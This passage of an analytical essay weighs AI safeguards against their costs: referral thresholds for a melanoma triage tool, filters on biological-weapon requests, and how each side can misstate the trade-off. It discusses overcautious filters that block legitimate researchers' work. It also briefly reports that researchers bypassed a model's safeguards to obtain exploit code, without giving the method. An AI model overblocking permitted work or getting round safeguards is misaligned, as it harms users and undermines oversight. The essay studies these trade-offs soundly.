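| Patients asked by Boone and colleagues (median) | Colonoscopy | 4,250, the most the survey offered |

NICE's figure supports keeping the present threshold, and the biopsy range narrowly does too. If a needless biopsy is twice as bad as a needless referral, 49 needless biopsies are as bad as 98 needless referrals. The survey answers strongly favour the lower threshold, since a colonoscopy is much worse than having a dermatologist look at a mole.

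There are reasons not to take the patients' figure literally. The researchers told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, doing 4,250 needless colonoscopies to find one more cancer would cause eight or nine perforations. Of the 47 people who at first refused to limit the number of false alarms, 16 changed their minds when the researchers stressed the harms again. A health service also has to pay for everybody's colonoscopies and find staff to perform them, which a patient answering a survey does not.

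Still, Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* also preferred more false alarms to a missed cancer. Surveys disagree on how many false alarms are acceptable for each life saved. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports 205. It also cites two breast cancer surveys, one that found 48 and another in which 63% of women thought 500 or more reasonable. The triage provider therefore can't look up the correct ratio, which is another reason to check the decision across a plausible range of ratios.

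### Objections to putting the harms on one scale

Some people doubt that a correct ratio exists. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that some health harms can't be ranked exactly against each other. Suppose a doctor can't say whether one missed melanoma or 98 needless referrals is worse. If they were equally bad, 97 referrals would be less bad than the melanoma. But the doctor would probably find 97 just as hard to compare with the melanoma. In that case, neither harm is worse and they aren't equal, which Herlitz calls incommensurability.

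One response is to keep the harms separate and rule out an option only if it is clearly worse than another. Herlitz warns that this can waste benefits over a series of decisions. Suppose two clinics regard any ratio from 50 to 150 needless referrals per melanoma found as neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. One rejects a safeguard that would find a melanoma for 60 needless referrals, and the other adopts one that finds a melanoma for 140. Each decision is defensible on its own, but if both clinics had decided the other way, together they would have found the same number of melanomas with 80 fewer needless referrals.

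The other response is to use a single scale and accept that it misrepresents some of the values. Either way, the provider still has to set the threshold. It can at least report melanomas and referrals separately, along with the ratio the threshold implies, so that patients and clinics can object to that ratio.

### Rare catastrophes

The triage provider can count missed melanomas, but a developer that filters requests about biological weapons may never observe the harm it wants to prevent, and nobody knows how likely that harm is.

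Suppose a filter blocks a million harmless requests a year, and each block wastes five minutes of somebody's time. At £30 an hour, the loss is £2.5 million. If a catastrophe would do £100 billion of harm, the result depends almost entirely on how much the filter reduces the chance of one:

| Reduction in the yearly chance | Harm prevented per year | Harm prevented divided by loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £100 million | 40 |
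| 1 in 40,000 | £2.5 million | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | £10,000 | 0.004 |

This kind of uncertainty can favour a wide margin. If a developer thinks that estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the filter prevents 20 times as much harm as it causes. The developer can also relax a filter later, but can't undo a catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was adopting stricter safeguards because "we can't rule it out", referring to the risk that its model would help a novice build a far more destructive weapon. The company could relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

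This resembles the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an action that may cause severe harm even if the science is uncertain. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann sees that principle in the Act's bans on uses such as social scoring. For high-risk systems, Teichmann thinks the Act relies more on proportionality, which matches the strictness of a safeguard to the size of the risk.

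But blocking too much can also cause severe harm, since some of the million blocked requests may come from people developing a vaccine or repairing a hospital's software. If the filter raised the yearly chance of an equally bad epidemic by 1 in 1,000, that would cancel even the largest benefit in the table. Nobody knows that probability either, so the case for precaution applies to overblocking as well as to misuse.

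A safeguard also prevents little harm if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the filter flags more harmless coding requests. Preventing this misuse was therefore a weak reason to accept more false alarms, but the company also had to resolve the US government concerns that had led to export controls on the model.

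A wide margin is easiest to defend if the harm would be irreversible, the loss is temporary, and the developer has committed to tests that could narrow the margin. Fable 5's broad biology filter fits this description for most users, since Anthropic narrowed it after two months. Professional biologists still can't use the model for their research, so their loss has lasted much longer.

### When the loss and the harm fall on different people

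A total can look favourable even if one group bears most of the loss. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" in the life sciences, while everyone benefits from the protection against misuse. In the police searches, looser settings may help crime victims but put innocent people with similar faces under suspicion.

It matters whether the people who bear the harm also get the benefit. Someone who uses the triage tool accepts a risk of a needless referral in return for a better chance of finding their own melanoma, but the extra referrals may also make people who never used the tool wait longer for a dermatologist. A person whom the police wrongly question gets little in return, so they still have a complaint even though the searches do more good than harm overall.

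Health planners sometimes give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose the triage provider can do only one round of retraining. With more clinic photographs, the tool would find 1.0 more melanoma per 1,000 users, all on lighter skin. With more photographs of darker skin, it would find 0.8 more, all in the group it now serves worst. The second option is better if a melanoma found in that group counts for more than 1.25 times as much as one found on lighter skin. Herlitz's objection applies here too, because there may be no exact weight that everyone should accept. Harms to rights are even harder to weigh. As Teichmann notes, the AI Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks but gives no figure for how much of either is acceptable.

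### How each side can misstate the loss

A developer who doesn't want a safeguard can exaggerate the performance loss by testing a crude version. For example, judging biology filters by the one Fable 5 launched with would have overstated the loss, because Anthropic later removed many of that filter's diversions. A developer can also choose a measure that makes the safeguard look worse, such as accuracy for the triage tool.

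People on either side can use the results of a small test to support their position. From the earlier test on 200 photographs, an opponent of the safeguard could report a possible loss of almost four points, and a supporter could report no significant loss. Running several small tests and reporting only one is more misleading. If the true loss is one point and a team runs five such tests, the worst result will be a loss of about 2.6 points on average, and the best will be a gain of about 0.6.

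A safeguard's advocates can understate the loss by averaging it over people who never encounter the safeguard, or by leaving out delays and staff time. They may also hide the safeguard, and people who don't know it has affected an answer may blame the model or their own question. Fortune (2026) reports that after users objected, Anthropic decided to make visible the Fable 5 safeguards that limit help with developing advanced language models, and that a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

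Advocates can exaggerate the benefit too, for instance by counting every melanoma found as a life saved. Of the 95 melanomas in the study by Marchetti and colleagues, 49 were still confined to the outermost layer of the skin, and a doctor might have caught some of these later without serious harm. The choice of unit can also change the impression. Vickers and colleagues explain that expressing net benefit as needless procedures avoided instead of cases found doesn't change which option is better.

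### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs the test plan, the date the team fixed its measures and margin, and both versions' answers to each case. With these, the reviewer can recalculate the loss and its interval, check each group, and see whether the team changed its measures after seeing the results.

The reviewer should also ask for every version of the safeguard that the team tried, including any it left out of its report. For each one, *Operationalising “As Far As Possible”* recommends recording the expected reduction in risk, the loss of performance, any side effects and a specific reason for rejection. *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, suggests a table of the measures that conflict and the limit the team set for each. If the team tested only one strict setting, the reviewer can ask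 it to test a setting halfway between that one and the present one.

Evidence about the protection needs the same scrutiny as evidence about the loss. US government researchers tested Fable 5's old and new cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of additional harmless requests the new filter flags, so a reader can't tell whether the extra protection was worth the loss.

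Finally, the reviewer should find out who made the decision. The Standard Intelligence guide assigns the decision to a senior AI governance lead, who can't delegate it to the development team. It also recommends a review every quarter, and an immediate one after a serious incident or a major change. The guide relies on the older wording of Article 9, but a provider can keep the same kind of record under the current text.

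### A completed record for the triage tool

In the record below, the provider rejects the lower threshold and adopts the retrained model. A strict reviewer could still object, because the interval for missed melanomas extends above the health service's limit and the tool performs poorly on darker skin. The last column shows which entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Tell adults whether to see a dermatologist about a skin lesion, if nobody else would examine it | Invented |
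| Safeguard considered | A lower decision threshold for every user | Invented |
| Harm avoided | 1.0 more melanoma caught per 1,000 users (95% interval 0.6 to 1.4), based on 400 archived melanomas | Calculated from invented results |
| Measured loss | 98 more needless referrals per 1,000 users (95% interval 85 to 111), based on 2,000 photographs of harmless lesions | Calculated from invented results |
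| Implied ratio | 98 needless referrals for each extra melanoma (95% interval 67 to 173) | Calculated from invented results |
| Published comparison | About 32 needless referrals for each cancer, from a 3% referral threshold | NICE |
| Required level and its basis | At most 1 missed melanoma per 1,000 users, the health service's limit; at most 250 referrals, the number of appointments | Invented |
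| Alternatives tried | Threshold that fills 250 appointments: misses 1.5 melanomas. Lower threshold for changed moles only: misses 1.3. Retrained model: misses 1.0 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.5) and makes 10 more needless referrals than the present version (1 to 18) | Invented |
| Decision | Reject the lower threshold, which would need 313 appointments. Adopt the retrained model, which needs 225 | Invented |
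| Remaining risk | On darker skin, the retrained model caught 14 of 20 melanomas (95% interval 48% to 85%), and its false positive rate rose by 5.0 points (0.9 to 9.1). The instructions give these figures and tell people with darker skin to have a suspicious mole examined whatever the result | Invented |
| Signed by | Head of clinical governance, who does not belong to the development team, on 10 May 2027 | Invented |
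| What would reopen the decision | More than 1 missed melanoma per 1,000 users in follow-up; sensitivity below 85% in a test on 200 more melanomas on darker skin; 320 appointments, enough to try a lower threshold with the retrained model; a serious incident, a new group of users or a major change to the model. Review every three months in any case | Invented |
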